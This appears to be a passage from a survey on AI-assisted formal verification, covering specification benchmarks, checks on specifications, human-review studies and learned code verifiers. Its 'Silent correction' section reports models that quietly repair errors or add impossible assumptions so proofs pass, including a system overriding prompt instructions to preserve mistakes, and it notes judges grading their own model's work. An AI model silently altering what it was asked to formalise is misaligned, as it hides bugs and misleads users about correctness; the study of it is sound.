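*Verus-SpecGym* tested stronger models on 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test case for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. When the researchers had GPT-5.3-Codex write Python code for 187 problems where its specification was wrong, it solved 153 of them. A model that can write a correct program may still be unable to state precisely what makes the program correct.

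The newest results are more encouraging, although they concern mathematics. Zhang and colleagues asked models to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. In a separate sample of 59 cases, this rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers 91.5% of the time. One system tested was an agent that used GPT-5.2, so one judge was grading its own model's work. The agent's translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements and counted as faithful for 57.7%. (An earlier version of the paper, which Tolmach and Klaus quote, gave 89.5% and 60.5%.) People who read the translations that compiled but were rejected confirmed that about four fifths had real errors.

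GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each model. Other models reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only four to translation errors. They attributed most of the others to GPT-5.2 rejecting a correct translation or to a fault in the textbook statement. Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it partly assessed its own work, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have trained on them. Even so, the results suggest that a current model can translate short, clear statements with few errors.

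A judge with fixed error rates becomes less useful as models improve, because a larger share of its rejections are false alarms. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of them and 70 faithful ones, so most rejections are right. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 faithful ones, so more than nine in ten rejections are wrong.

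### Silent correction

Tests of translation usually start from correct statements. But in software, the request or the code may contain a mistake, and a translator that repairs the mistake will hide it, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction.

To measure it, they took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that experts had found free of errors. A language model altered each step slightly to make it false. The system under test then translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the translations are faithful, the original should be provable and the altered version refutable. If the prover instead proves the translation of the altered step, the system has almost certainly corrected the error or, as Kimina did, added an impossible assumption.

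All four models that had been fine-tuned for translation into Lean did this often. On the three harder sets of problems, Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, did it most often. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did it less. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to produce provable statements.

The study's method can show that a system is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. A system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. The study also did not test programs, where silently correcting errors would be harmful. If a model translated a faulty function into Lean as the programmer must have intended it, rather than as written, the proof would succeed but the bug would remain in the code.

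Compiler errors can encourage these repairs. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 2% of the correct steps but 18% of the incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes do not match. The faithful translation would not compile, so the system kept revising it until it had fixed the student's error, despite instructions in its prompt to preserve mistakes.

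Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 compiler feedback and no other tools. The number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number of faithful ones rose from 45 to 127, but the share of compiling translations that were faithful fell from 83% to 63%. Compiling is weaker evidence that a translation is faithful when the model has had many attempts, and the problem may get worse if training rewards a model for completing proofs.

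### Checking the specification

A person can read the specification but may overlook its faults. Several procedures can help by comparing it with sources such as examples, the code or the original description.

#### Trying right and wrong outputs

The most direct check is to run the specification on cases with known answers. For `largest`, the precondition should accept [5, 3, 7] and reject the empty list. Given [5, 3, 7], the postcondition should accept 7 and reject 0, 3 and 8. The specification "the result is at least 0" fails this check because it accepts 0.

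Specifications are logical formulas, which a computer can't always run. *Verus-SpecGym* therefore first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects each case. If the proof fails, it converts the formula into ordinary Rust code and runs it. Many of its wrong outputs come from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. Without the cases that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3-Codex would have appeared to succeed on 76.6% of the problems instead of 57.8%.

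In *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues measured what such cases miss. They took correct specifications, made 943 small changes certain to alter the meaning, and counted how many their test cases detected.

| Change to the specification | Number | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition excludes valid inputs | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition allows invalid inputs | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition allows wrong outputs | 415 | 334 |
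| Postcondition forbids right outputs | 72 | 0 |

The 81 undetected weak postconditions, about a fifth of the total, matter most because a wrong program could satisfy them. An example explains the zero in the last row. Suppose the task is to return the position of any largest element, but the specification requires the first. For [7, 7], positions 0 and 1 are both correct. If all the correct outputs come from one program that returns the first position, no case will include position 1, and the fault will go undetected. This kind of fault is less dangerous because it makes a verifier reject correct programs rather than accept wrong ones.

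#### Changing the code

Mutation testing makes a small change to the code and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not rule out that change. Suppose the postcondition of `largest` requires only that the result be in the list. Changing `>` to `<` in the comparison makes the function return the smallest element, which is also in the list. The verifier accepts the changed function because the specification doesn't distinguish the largest element from the smallest.

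Some surviving changes are harmless, so someone has to judge each one. For example, replacing `>` with `>=` has no effect on the result of `largest`. A failed proof can also make a weak specification look stronger than it is, because the solver may have run out of time or the changed code may need a different loop invariant. The method is also slow, since every change requires another attempt at verification.

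#### Coverage analysis

Tomb and Joshi obtain similar information from a single proof. They label each statement, assumption and goal in the program. The solver proves the program correct by showing that assuming it is incorrect leads to a contradiction, and it can then list the labels that the contradiction depended on. Anything whose label is not on the list was not used in the proof.

If a line of code is missing, the specification places no limits on that line or the program never reaches it. If an assumption is missing, the proof did not need it. If a goal is missing, the solver proved it vacuously, as when Dafny "found" the number 45 in [42, 43]. An older technique, smoke testing, looks for the contradictions behind such vacuous proofs by inserting the claim "false" at various points and checking whether the verifier can prove it.

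In one of Tomb and Joshi's examples, Dafny verifies a binary search that has no postcondition, so Dafny proves only that the program reads valid positions in the list. Coverage analysis shows that the proof did not depend on the lines that return the answer or on the precondition that the list is sorted. Both findings are signs that the proof does not show that the search works.

However, coverage analysis can miss weak postconditions. A line counts as covered if at least one change to it could make the proof fail. In the program that always returns 0, the line `result := 0` is covered because changing 0 to −1 would violate the requirement that the result not be negative. But the specification would also accept any positive number, which mutation testing could reveal by changing 0 to 1. The solver may also list labels that the proof did not need, which hides some gaps.

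#### Comparing code, specification and description

*Clover* (2023) checks whether a function's code, formal specification and docstring (a comment in ordinary language) agree. Dafny first checks that the code satisfies the specification. To test whether the specification is too weak, *Clover* has a language model write new code from the specification alone, then checks whether that code behaves like the original. If the specification for `largest` said only "the result is at least 0", the model might well write a program that always returns 0, which would behave differently from a correct version.

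*Clover* compares the docstring with the specification and with the code. For each pair, it generates a new version of one from the other and checks whether the new version is equivalent to the original. This connects the specification to something the user can read, which mutation testing and coverage analysis do not do.

But checking whether two English descriptions mean the same thing requires a learned judge, and such judges miss errors. In *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications that it had written. The model that rebuilds the code could also guess a function's purpose from a name such as `MaxCorrect` and write the correct program from a bad specification.

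Agreement among the three parts is also weak evidence if one model wrote all of them, because they may all contain the same mistake, such as the wrong circle in the missile-interceptor experiment. Test cases from an independent source, such as hacks by human contestants, are more likely to expose a shared mistake.

### Comparing a model with the real system

When a proof is about a model of a large system, someone also has to check that the model behaves like the system. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can write such models in TLA+, which describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. It includes 11 systems, from a simple 213-line lock to parts of large distributed systems.

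It evaluates each model in four stages. The first two check that the syntax is valid and that the model runs. The third, conformance, compares the model with recorded runs of the real system. The fourth checks that the model satisfies properties the system should have, such as allowing only one process to hold a lock at a time.

For the conformance stage, the researchers add logging to the system, run it, and divide the log into steps, each consisting of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. A tool then checks whether the same action in the TLA+ model can lead from the first state to the second. In the ZooKeeper example, the real system ends a step with one vote from each server, while Claude's model ends it with two, so the step fails the check.

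The 2025 models did well on the simple lock, but the best conformance score was about 15% on etcd's implementation of Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent across computers. By May 2026, according to SIGOPS, leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on the required properties.

The models often reproduced textbook designs instead of describing the code. When the researchers asked Claude to model etcd's Raft implementation, the result closely followed the specification in the original Raft paper. Another error in the ZooKeeper model was that it rejected messages from a later round of voting. The real server updates its own round number and then processes the message, so the model left out something that happens in every election.

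As with models of processors, leaving out real behaviour is more dangerous than allowing behaviour that never occurs. But a model that allows too much could still get a high conformance score. For example, a model in which any action could lead to any state would match every recorded step. It would fail the checks on required properties, so both stages are needed.

The 46% average is for language models without specialised tools. *Specula* (2026) gives coding agents such as Claude Code tools to add logging to a system, write a TLA+ model of it and look for steps where the system and the model differ. The team that runs the benchmark also develops *Specula*, and SIGOPS reports that it gets full scores for conformance and properties on the current tasks.

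A full score still covers only the recorded behaviour. In one test of a lock, no run had used a particular operation, so the test gave no evidence about that part of the model. The comparison can also leave out details. If the model represents a log of entries by its length and the last entry, recorded runs can't show whether it handles the middle entries correctly. If the same agent writes the model and decides what to record, it may omit the same detail from both.

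Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator based on a precise definition of the programming language when a proof is meant to cover the code itself. Such a translator can have bugs too, but fixing one of its rules corrects every translation that uses the rule. For the design of a distributed system, they accept a simpler hand-written model, as long as someone shows that it represents the code's relevant behaviour.

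*Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), by the software-testing company Antithesis, reports an attempt to do this with tests. Researchers had long since proved the Raft method correct, but Antithesis had found bugs in every major implementation it tested, partly because the developers had changed or extended the method. The company used Claude Fable 5.2 to write TLA+ models of etcd's and HashiCorp's implementations. People chose which features to include and reviewed the safety properties.

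The team then alternated between checking the models, testing the real code and attempting proofs. Each activity exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. The team stopped when it could prove the main safety properties and every recorded test run matched the model. The proofs cover only the modeled features of the two designs after the fixes. The team used tests to compare the running code with the models, so the code could still differ from a model in an untested situation, where the proof might not apply.

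## Whether people can read specifications and trust them

In the Signal and Raft projects, people reviewed the formal properties before anyone relied on the proofs. Such a review protects users only if the reviewers can tell a good specification from a bad one. Much of Li and colleagues' case for symbolic checks depends on the same ability, since they want users to accept or discard a program based on properties those users understand. Several experiments have tested this ability, with mixed results.

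### Choosing which property to show

Li and colleagues' system generates far more properties than anyone would read, so it shows only one. A property that every program satisfies, such as "the output equals itself", is true but useless. The system therefore looks at the properties that the chosen program satisfies and shows the one that the fewest other sampled programs satisfy.

The rule follows from Bayes' rule. Consider all pairs of a sampled program and a property that it satisfies, and suppose each pair is equally likely. Let *N* be the number of pairs, *m*(*c*) the number of properties that the chosen program *c* satisfies, and *n*(*s*) the number of sampled programs that satisfy the property *s*. Then P(*c*) = *m*(*c*)/*N*, P(*s*) = *n*(*s*)/*N*, and P(*s* | *c*) = 1/*m*(*c*). For any property that *c* satisfies, Bayes' rule gives:

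P(*c* | *s*) = P(*s* | *c*) × P(*c*) / P(*s*) = 1/*n*(*s*)

This is the probability that someone who knows only the property would correctly guess which program it describes. It is highest when *n*(*s*) is smallest.

Suppose the request is for the largest element of a list, and a model has written five programs and three properties. The system tries each property on the lists [3, 7, 5] and [-5, -2].

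| Program returns | Results | Result is a whole number | Result is in the list | No element exceeds the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest element | 7, -2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Largest, starting from 0 | 7, 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| First element | 3, -5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Last element | 5, -2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smallest element | 3, -5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| *n*(*s*) | | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| P(*c* \| *s*) | | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

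The system would show the user the same property, "no element exceeds the result", for both the correct program and the start-from-zero program, so the user would get no hint of the bug. Li and colleagues want the property shown for a wrong program to be wrong too, so that the user notices. This would happen here if the model had also proposed "the result is at least 0". Only the start-from-zero program satisfies that property on both lists, so it would get a probability of 1, and a careful reader might object that the largest of several negative numbers is negative.

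The rule also works only if the sampled programs disagree. If all five were correct, every true property would score 1/5, and "the result is a whole number" would rank as high as a complete specification.

To test the rule, Li and colleagues showed 22 programmers, mostly computer science students, eight programs with three true properties each: the top-ranked, the bottom-ranked and a random one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each property helped show whether the program was correct. They preferred the top-ranked property to the random one (p < 0.05), but the average ratings differed by only 0.14 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a top-ranked property would get a higher rating than a random one only about 54% of the time.

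Li and colleagues conclude that the explanations their rule produces let people decide whether a program is correct. But participants rated how helpful a property seemed, and the study did not measure whether they judged the programs correctly. The user study in *SpecSyn* (2026) has the same limitation. Its 17 participants rated generated specifications about as highly as the reference ones, but they could have found a specification clear even if it was wrong.

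### Approving and rejecting tests

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, measured users' judgement. Their tool, TiCoder, generates several programs and several tests, shows the user one test at a time, and asks whether it matches what the user wants. TiCoder then discards the programs that fail an approved test or pass a rejected one.

TiCoder prefers tests that divide the remaining programs most evenly, because either answer then removes many of them. Of the five programs in the table, two return -2 for [-5, -2], so a user who approves -2 eliminates the other three. If the user then approves 7 for [3, 7, 5], only the correct program is left.

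Fifteen programmers each did three short tasks in which they had to find the one correct program among five suggestions, and they could run the code. The four wrong programs came from GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, and the correct one came from the benchmark that supplied the tasks. Without TiCoder, the programmers succeeded 40% of the time. When TiCoder first had them approve or reject two tests, they succeeded 84% of the time and reported less mental effort. When they had to supply the tests' expected outputs themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder.

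Part of the gain came from having fewer programs to choose from. After two correct answers, three or four suggestions remained, so a random guess would have succeeded 25% to 33% of the time instead of 20%. That increase is much smaller than the improvement the researchers measured.

People also misjudge tests. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the output 0 approved it, but half of those who had to write the output themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some people would also have approved a test that proposed 3. After either mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program.

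Like the rule for choosing properties, TiCoder depends on disagreement among the programs. If they all contain the same mistake, no test can separate them, and the user may never see the input that exposes it.

### Reading general rules

People find postconditions, which describe every input, harder to judge than tests, which each describe one. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each participant saw ten short, correct functions with postconditions written by language models and judged whether each postcondition was correct.

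The participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence averaged around 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted who did better.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the numbers two lists share, in order and without repeats. The faulty postcondition kept the repeats, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of the correct [1]. Of the participants who saw the correct postcondition, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the faulty one rejected it. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a TiCoder session on nearly the same task, in which the user settles the question of repeats by rejecting a single test. The studies had different participants and methods, so comparing them can't show how much the format matters, but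 the fault is easier to see in a concrete case.

Suppose 70 of 100 specifications are correct. At the rates in this experiment, a reviewer would approve about 52 of the correct ones and 15 of the 30 faulty ones. An approved specification would then have roughly a 77% chance of being correct, up from 70% without review.

This estimate leaves out the most dangerous kind of fault, a postcondition so weak that it accepts wrong answers. The experiment counted a postcondition as incorrect only if it would reject a right answer, so weak ones counted as correct. Participants separately rated how completely each postcondition described the function. For the correct postconditions, these ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with the share of bugs that the postcondition could catch. Kaufman and Murali take this as a sign that programmers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones, but the correlation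 is too low to rely on when judging a particular specification.

Some participants saw an English comment describing the postcondition, but even accurate comments made no significant difference to their judgements. Comments that left out a requirement made people more confident than no comment did, but those people judged less accurately than people with accurate comments. Having a model summarise formal specifications for reviewers may therefore speed up approvals without making them more accurate.

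#### Rules about time

Specifications of distributed systems and robots often use temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The words look familiar but have exact meanings that readers miss. In English, "the door stays locked until someone enters the code" can be true even if nobody ever enters the code, but in linear temporal logic the sentence is false in that case.

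In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and back. About half of one class of 57 students misread "until" in this way. Overall, the students got 23% to 24% of the translations into English wrong, and the researchers, who had all used the logic before, got 15% wrong. Both groups did worse at writing formulas, where the students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%.

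This difference favours having a model draft the specification and a person review it. But the most common error in writing specifications was omitting "always", which a reviewer could easily overlook. Without "always", a rule such as "if the alarm sounds, the door is unlocked" applies only to the first moment, so a system that breaks the rule a second later still satisfies the specification.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can tell what a specification guarantees. They gave 62 participants a game of capture the flag on a grid and a temporal-logic specification that limited how one team could move. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

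Participants did well when the specification was valid and badly when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped as soon as they found one winning plan, which is like accepting a program after one passing test. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants preferred the English but were not significantly more accurate with it. The 13 people who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

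Most of these participants were new to the notation and had only a short introduction, so specialists with more time might do considerably better. However, Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed people could interpret temporal-logic specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors. There is still little evidence about Lean, the language of many recent proofs. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes an experiment to test how well engineers and language models read five specifications in Lean and in another formal language, but it has not yet been run.

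### Whether proofs need readers

The best-known argument that people must be able to read a proof to trust it comes from De Millo and colleagues, who argued in 1979 that mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem through a social process. They explain its proof to each other, restate it in their own terms, and use the theorem in other proofs and generalise it, finding many of the errors along the way. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw.

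"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argues that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it, discussing it and using its results. It says proofs about programs can't go through this process because they are so long, shallow and tedious that nobody will ever read them. The paper imagines a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer could believe the message only on faith, and would still not know within what limits the program works or what happens outside them.

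They also warned that people who believe a program can't fail may remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language made for verification, had left out special provisions for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, reply that people don't have to read such proofs, because machines can check them. They cite Maurer, who in 1979 compared this to the way programmers trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces. They add that the social process also has limits. Referees spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and reported that they believed it but couldn't check it thoroughly. Hales then started a project to check it with proof assistants. Leslie Lamport,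 who answered De Millo and colleagues in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, later wrote that their article made excellent observations but attacked a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

The reply works for the proofs themselves, even the 180 million lines of Rocq about open-source libraries. But a machine can't check whether the specification is the right one. De Millo and colleagues had pointed out that software requirements start informal, so the step from them to a formal specification must be informal too. Maurer accepted this and said correctness has a formal part and an informal part, both necessary.

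Specifications therefore still benefit from a social process, and some get one. For example, many projects share the official RISC-V model, and one of them found a bug in it while trying to complete a proof. But a specification that an agent writes for a single function may have only one reader or none.

### Bug reports and claims about every input

Keles has renewed the concern about readers now that AI writes proofs. People used to trust projects such as CompCert and seL4 partly because other researchers had reviewed and built on them, and even those projects had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has since increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can keep up with.

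Keles argues that a bug report is easier to confirm than a proof because a bug report concerns one input and a proof concerns all of them. Anyone can run the program on the input reported to make it fail, but nobody can confirm that the program works for all inputs by running it.

The asymmetry is real, but it helps mainly with rejecting code. A bug report is a reason not to use a program, but a lack of reports shows only that nobody has found a failure yet. Confirming a bug report also requires knowing the right answer, and when Fakhoury and colleagues asked participants what was missing from the list [1, 2, 4, 6], half got it wrong.

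Keles is optimistic about verification overall but expects it to suit some kinds of software better than others. In Keles's analogy, a database is like a car's engine, which has a clear job that engineers can define. A user interface is like the seat, whose design depends on guidelines and taste rather than a formula. People will learn more about whether an interface is right by trying it out than by reading its specification.

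Concrete cases can also make general claims easier to review. When Kaufman and Murali's team asked ten more programmers to think aloud, the programmers used a specific counterexample in 18 of the 29 times they judged a postcondition wrong. Of the 12 judgements that relied at least partly on intuition, seven were mistaken. A tool could find such counterexamples for the reader. For the specification "the result is at least 0", it could show that 8 would be an acceptable answer for [5, 3, 7], which makes the weakness obvious. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest showing example runs beside a specification, or asking people to pick the valid one from several instead of approving one on its own. These ideas still need testing.

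### What a person can do with a probability

A learned verifier's score can help a person decide whether to check code by hand, even though it gives them no specification to read. Suppose a function has a calibrated score of 0.93, a thorough manual check costs $50, and an undetected bug would cost $500. Accepting the function unchecked has an expected cost of 0.07 × $500 = $35, so the check isn't worth $50. If a bug would cost $10,000, the expected cost rises to $700, and somebody should check the function. The person deciding doesn't need to understand the code or any formal notation.

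The calculation depends on the score being calibrated. To check that, the team needs a record of earlier scores and of which programs turned out to be correct. Approving a specification is also risky, but reviewers rarely have a number for that risk, and the confidence ratings in these experiments would have been a poor substitute.

A score for a whole program doesn't help anyone find or fix the bug, but scores for its parts might, depending on what they measure. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, had 30 programmers correct code from OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. Highlighting the parts Codex had given the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. In one example, the highlight fell on a function's name, which had a low probability only because many names would have worked, while the error was a 1 that should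 have been −1.

Highlighting the pieces that programmers were most likely to change did help participants finish faster and make more targeted edits. The researchers predicted these changes using corrections that nine other programmers had already made to the same code, so the result shows that good predictions are useful, but not that a tool can make them for new code. Participants strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. They also wanted explanations of the highlights to help them diagnose the bugs. A failing test can provide one by giving the programmer an input to trace through the code.

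## How learned verifiers predict correctness and what their scores promise

How much a team can rely on a verifier's scores depends on the verifier's design, its training and the programs it scores. Four designs are common.

| Design | Input | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The request and one program, sometimes with the results of running it | Whether earlier programs passed their tests | A score |
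| Reward model for coding agents | The request and the record of the agent's work | Whether the agent's patch passed its tests | A score |
| Judge that reasons in words | The request and the code, or the agent's record | Test results, or only the model's general training | A written analysis and a verdict |
| Probe | Numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads the code | Pairs of correct and wrong programs | A score |

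The training signal usually comes from tests, so a verifier can learn to accept the kinds of wrong programs that the tests missed.

### Classifiers and reward models

In 2022, Inala and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether generated programs were correct. LEVER, a 2023 system, also gave the verifier the results of running each program. Both dealt with short programs. A coding agent may read files, run commands and revise its patch many times, so a reward model for agents usually takes as input the whole trajectory, the step-by-step record of that work.

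Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained such a model from a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters. They collected trajectories from agents running Qwen3-Coder and Claude models, labelled each one by whether its patch passed the tests, and taught the model to answer YES or NO. The score compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

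If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Most trajectories were too long for the version of the verifier that could read 32,000 tokens (pieces of words), so it could score only 12.5% of them. A version that could read 128,000 tokens could score 99.5%.

Shum and colleagues tested the finished model on 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, its AUC was 0.768. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model put about 23 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order. Two earlier reward models had AUCs of 0.752 and 0.740. Part of each figure may come from recognising easy tasks, since the two attempts in a pair can be at different tasks.

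### Judges that reason in words

A one-word answer gives the user no reasoning to examine. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained another 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write an analysis before its verdict. First, GPT-5.5 compared successful and failed attempts at the same tasks and described what had made the difference. The Qwen3 model learned to imitate these analyses on 10,390 trajectories. It then went through reinforcement learning on roughly 109,000 more, with a reward when its verdict matched the test results.

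On 43,445 trajectories from tasks kept out of training, accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after imitation and 78% after reinforcement learning. But 66% of these trajectories were successful, so a verifier that accepted everything would also have been right 66% of the time. The original model rejected only 51 of the 14,704 failed attempts.

The final model accepted 85% of the successful attempts and 36% of the failed ones. Of the attempts it accepted, 82% were correct. The share of failed attempts it accepted ranged from 23% to 48% depending on the source of the tasks. It was highest on R2E-Gym, where the model's overall accuracy was 62%, lower than if it had accepted every attempt. The model had trained on all three sources, but Hu and Chong suspect that it saw too few examples from R2E-Gym. They evaluated only the model's verdicts and have not yet checked whether its written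 analyses are sound.

Language models can also judge code without special training, but early results were poor. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) collected 5,352 pairs of good and bad answers to coding tasks, and every judge was substantially less accurate on these than on earlier sets. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews such studies and notes that smaller or open models often accepted incorrect code.

More recent judges do better, and their instructions make a large difference. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, had Claude models judge whether an agent's patch would produce the same test results as the official fix. The models could explore the project's files but not run its code. With ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 87.0% of 200 patches. A template that made it state what each patch changed and trace every test through the code raised this to 93.0%. The smaller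 Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 91.5% with the template, higher than Opus without it, though newer models have since replaced both.

In one example, two patches to Django, a framework for building websites, were meant to print years with two digits. One patch called `format`, which a judge with ordinary instructions treated as Python's built-in function. The template required the judge to trace the call, which led it to a different `format` defined in the same file. That function takes a date and crashes when given a number.

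These figures are better than most users could expect, because the judge had an official fix for comparison and could read the tests. On a harder set of 170 pairs of agents' patches, the template raised accuracy from 78% to 89%, but the judge still called 17% of the non-equivalent pairs equivalent. When the judge still made mistakes in the official-fix experiment, it sometimes traced the code incompletely, guessed what outside libraries did from their function names, or noticed a real difference but dismissed it.

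### Whether running the code helps

Running the Django patch would have exposed the crash at once. But running a program only shows what it does, and judging whether it is correct also requires knowing what it should do. If the user supplies no tests, somebody has to work out the expected behaviour.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write programs that check solutions to 222 tasks. For each task, an agent received the instructions and a working environment, and its program had to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden cases. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result of the 19 models tested in a shared set-up. Its programs rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the valid ones. On tasks that involved changing code, the 19 models' programs accepted on average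 40% of the valid solutions.

Some checks written by GPT-5.5 accepted a fix only if it changed a particular place in the code, so they rejected valid fixes elsewhere without testing whether those fixes worked. The agents often missed such faults because they tested their checks only on solutions that made the same assumption, or never confirmed that any correct solution passed.

The high rejection rates also overstate how well the checks detect invalid solutions. In detailed records for nine models, 88% to 96% of the wrongly rejected solutions came from checks that rejected every case for their task. Such a check rejects every invalid solution but is useless for telling valid solutions from invalid ones.

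So execution helps most when there is a reliable source for what should happen. A verifier that runs nothing can still benefit from execution by reading the agent's trajectory, which contains the output of any commands the agent ran. This may partly explain why the reward model of Shum and colleagues picked better attempts than two rivals that generated and ran tests.

### Probes of internal activations

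As a language model reads a program, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called hidden states, or activations. A probe searches these numbers for a pattern that separates correct programs from wrong ones. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, built one as follows:

1. For each training task, give the model the request with a correct program and, separately, the same request with a wrong one.
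2. Record the hidden state at the last token in every layer.
3. Subtract one hidden state from the other, and find the direction along which these differences vary most.
4. Choose the layer whose direction best separates pairs that played no part in step 3.
5. Score a new program by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

The probe works without running the program or having the model generate text. When it had to pick the one correct program out of four, it was more accurate than both the probability the model assigned to the code and the model's stated confidence. Its accuracy ranged from 41% to 63%, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing.

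A follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), tested how much this depends on the method, the prompt, the place where the hidden states are read, and the source of the training pairs. A simpler method, which subtracts the average hidden state of the wrong programs from that of the correct ones, worked better. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that use outside libraries, the best settings reached 71% to 77% with each of four models.

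The probes were less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. Averaged over all settings, accuracy on BigCodeBench was 52% when the training pairs came from the same benchmark, 35% when they came from another set of programming tasks, and 22%, no better than guessing, when they came from tasks written by a language model. On the simpler HumanEval tasks, the average fell only from 50% to 43% and 42%.

Ribeiro and colleagues expected a cleaner signal from pairs of programs that differed only in one inserted bug. A probe trained on these pairs separated new pairs with 83.3% accuracy, but it picked the correct BigCodeBench program only 19.6% of the time. The ability to tell a correct program from a buggy copy is evidently different from the ability to judge independently written programs.

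Probes can also pick up features that have little to do with correctness. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that reads only the prompt, before the model has written any code. Prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether the first attempt would pass. A probe should therefore beat such simple predictors before anyone credits it with detecting correctness. The models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so probes of much larger models may behave differently.

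### Subtler errors and real users

Judges also do worse when the errors come from a stronger model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) collected wrong programs that had passed a benchmark's original tests but failed a larger set. The judges had to distinguish these from correct programs without running any code. GPT-5.6 had an AUC of 0.96 on errors by two very small models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUC fell from about 0.89 on those errors to 0.62 on its own, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro's fell from 0.79 to 0.64 in the same comparison.

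Each of the two judges did about as badly on the other's errors as on its own. This suggests that the errors were harder to spot, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out that judges are lenient towards their own code. Zhang presents these results as exploratory because they cover one benchmark and two main judges. For comparison, code length alone gave AUCs of 0.67 and 0.63 on the small models' programs.

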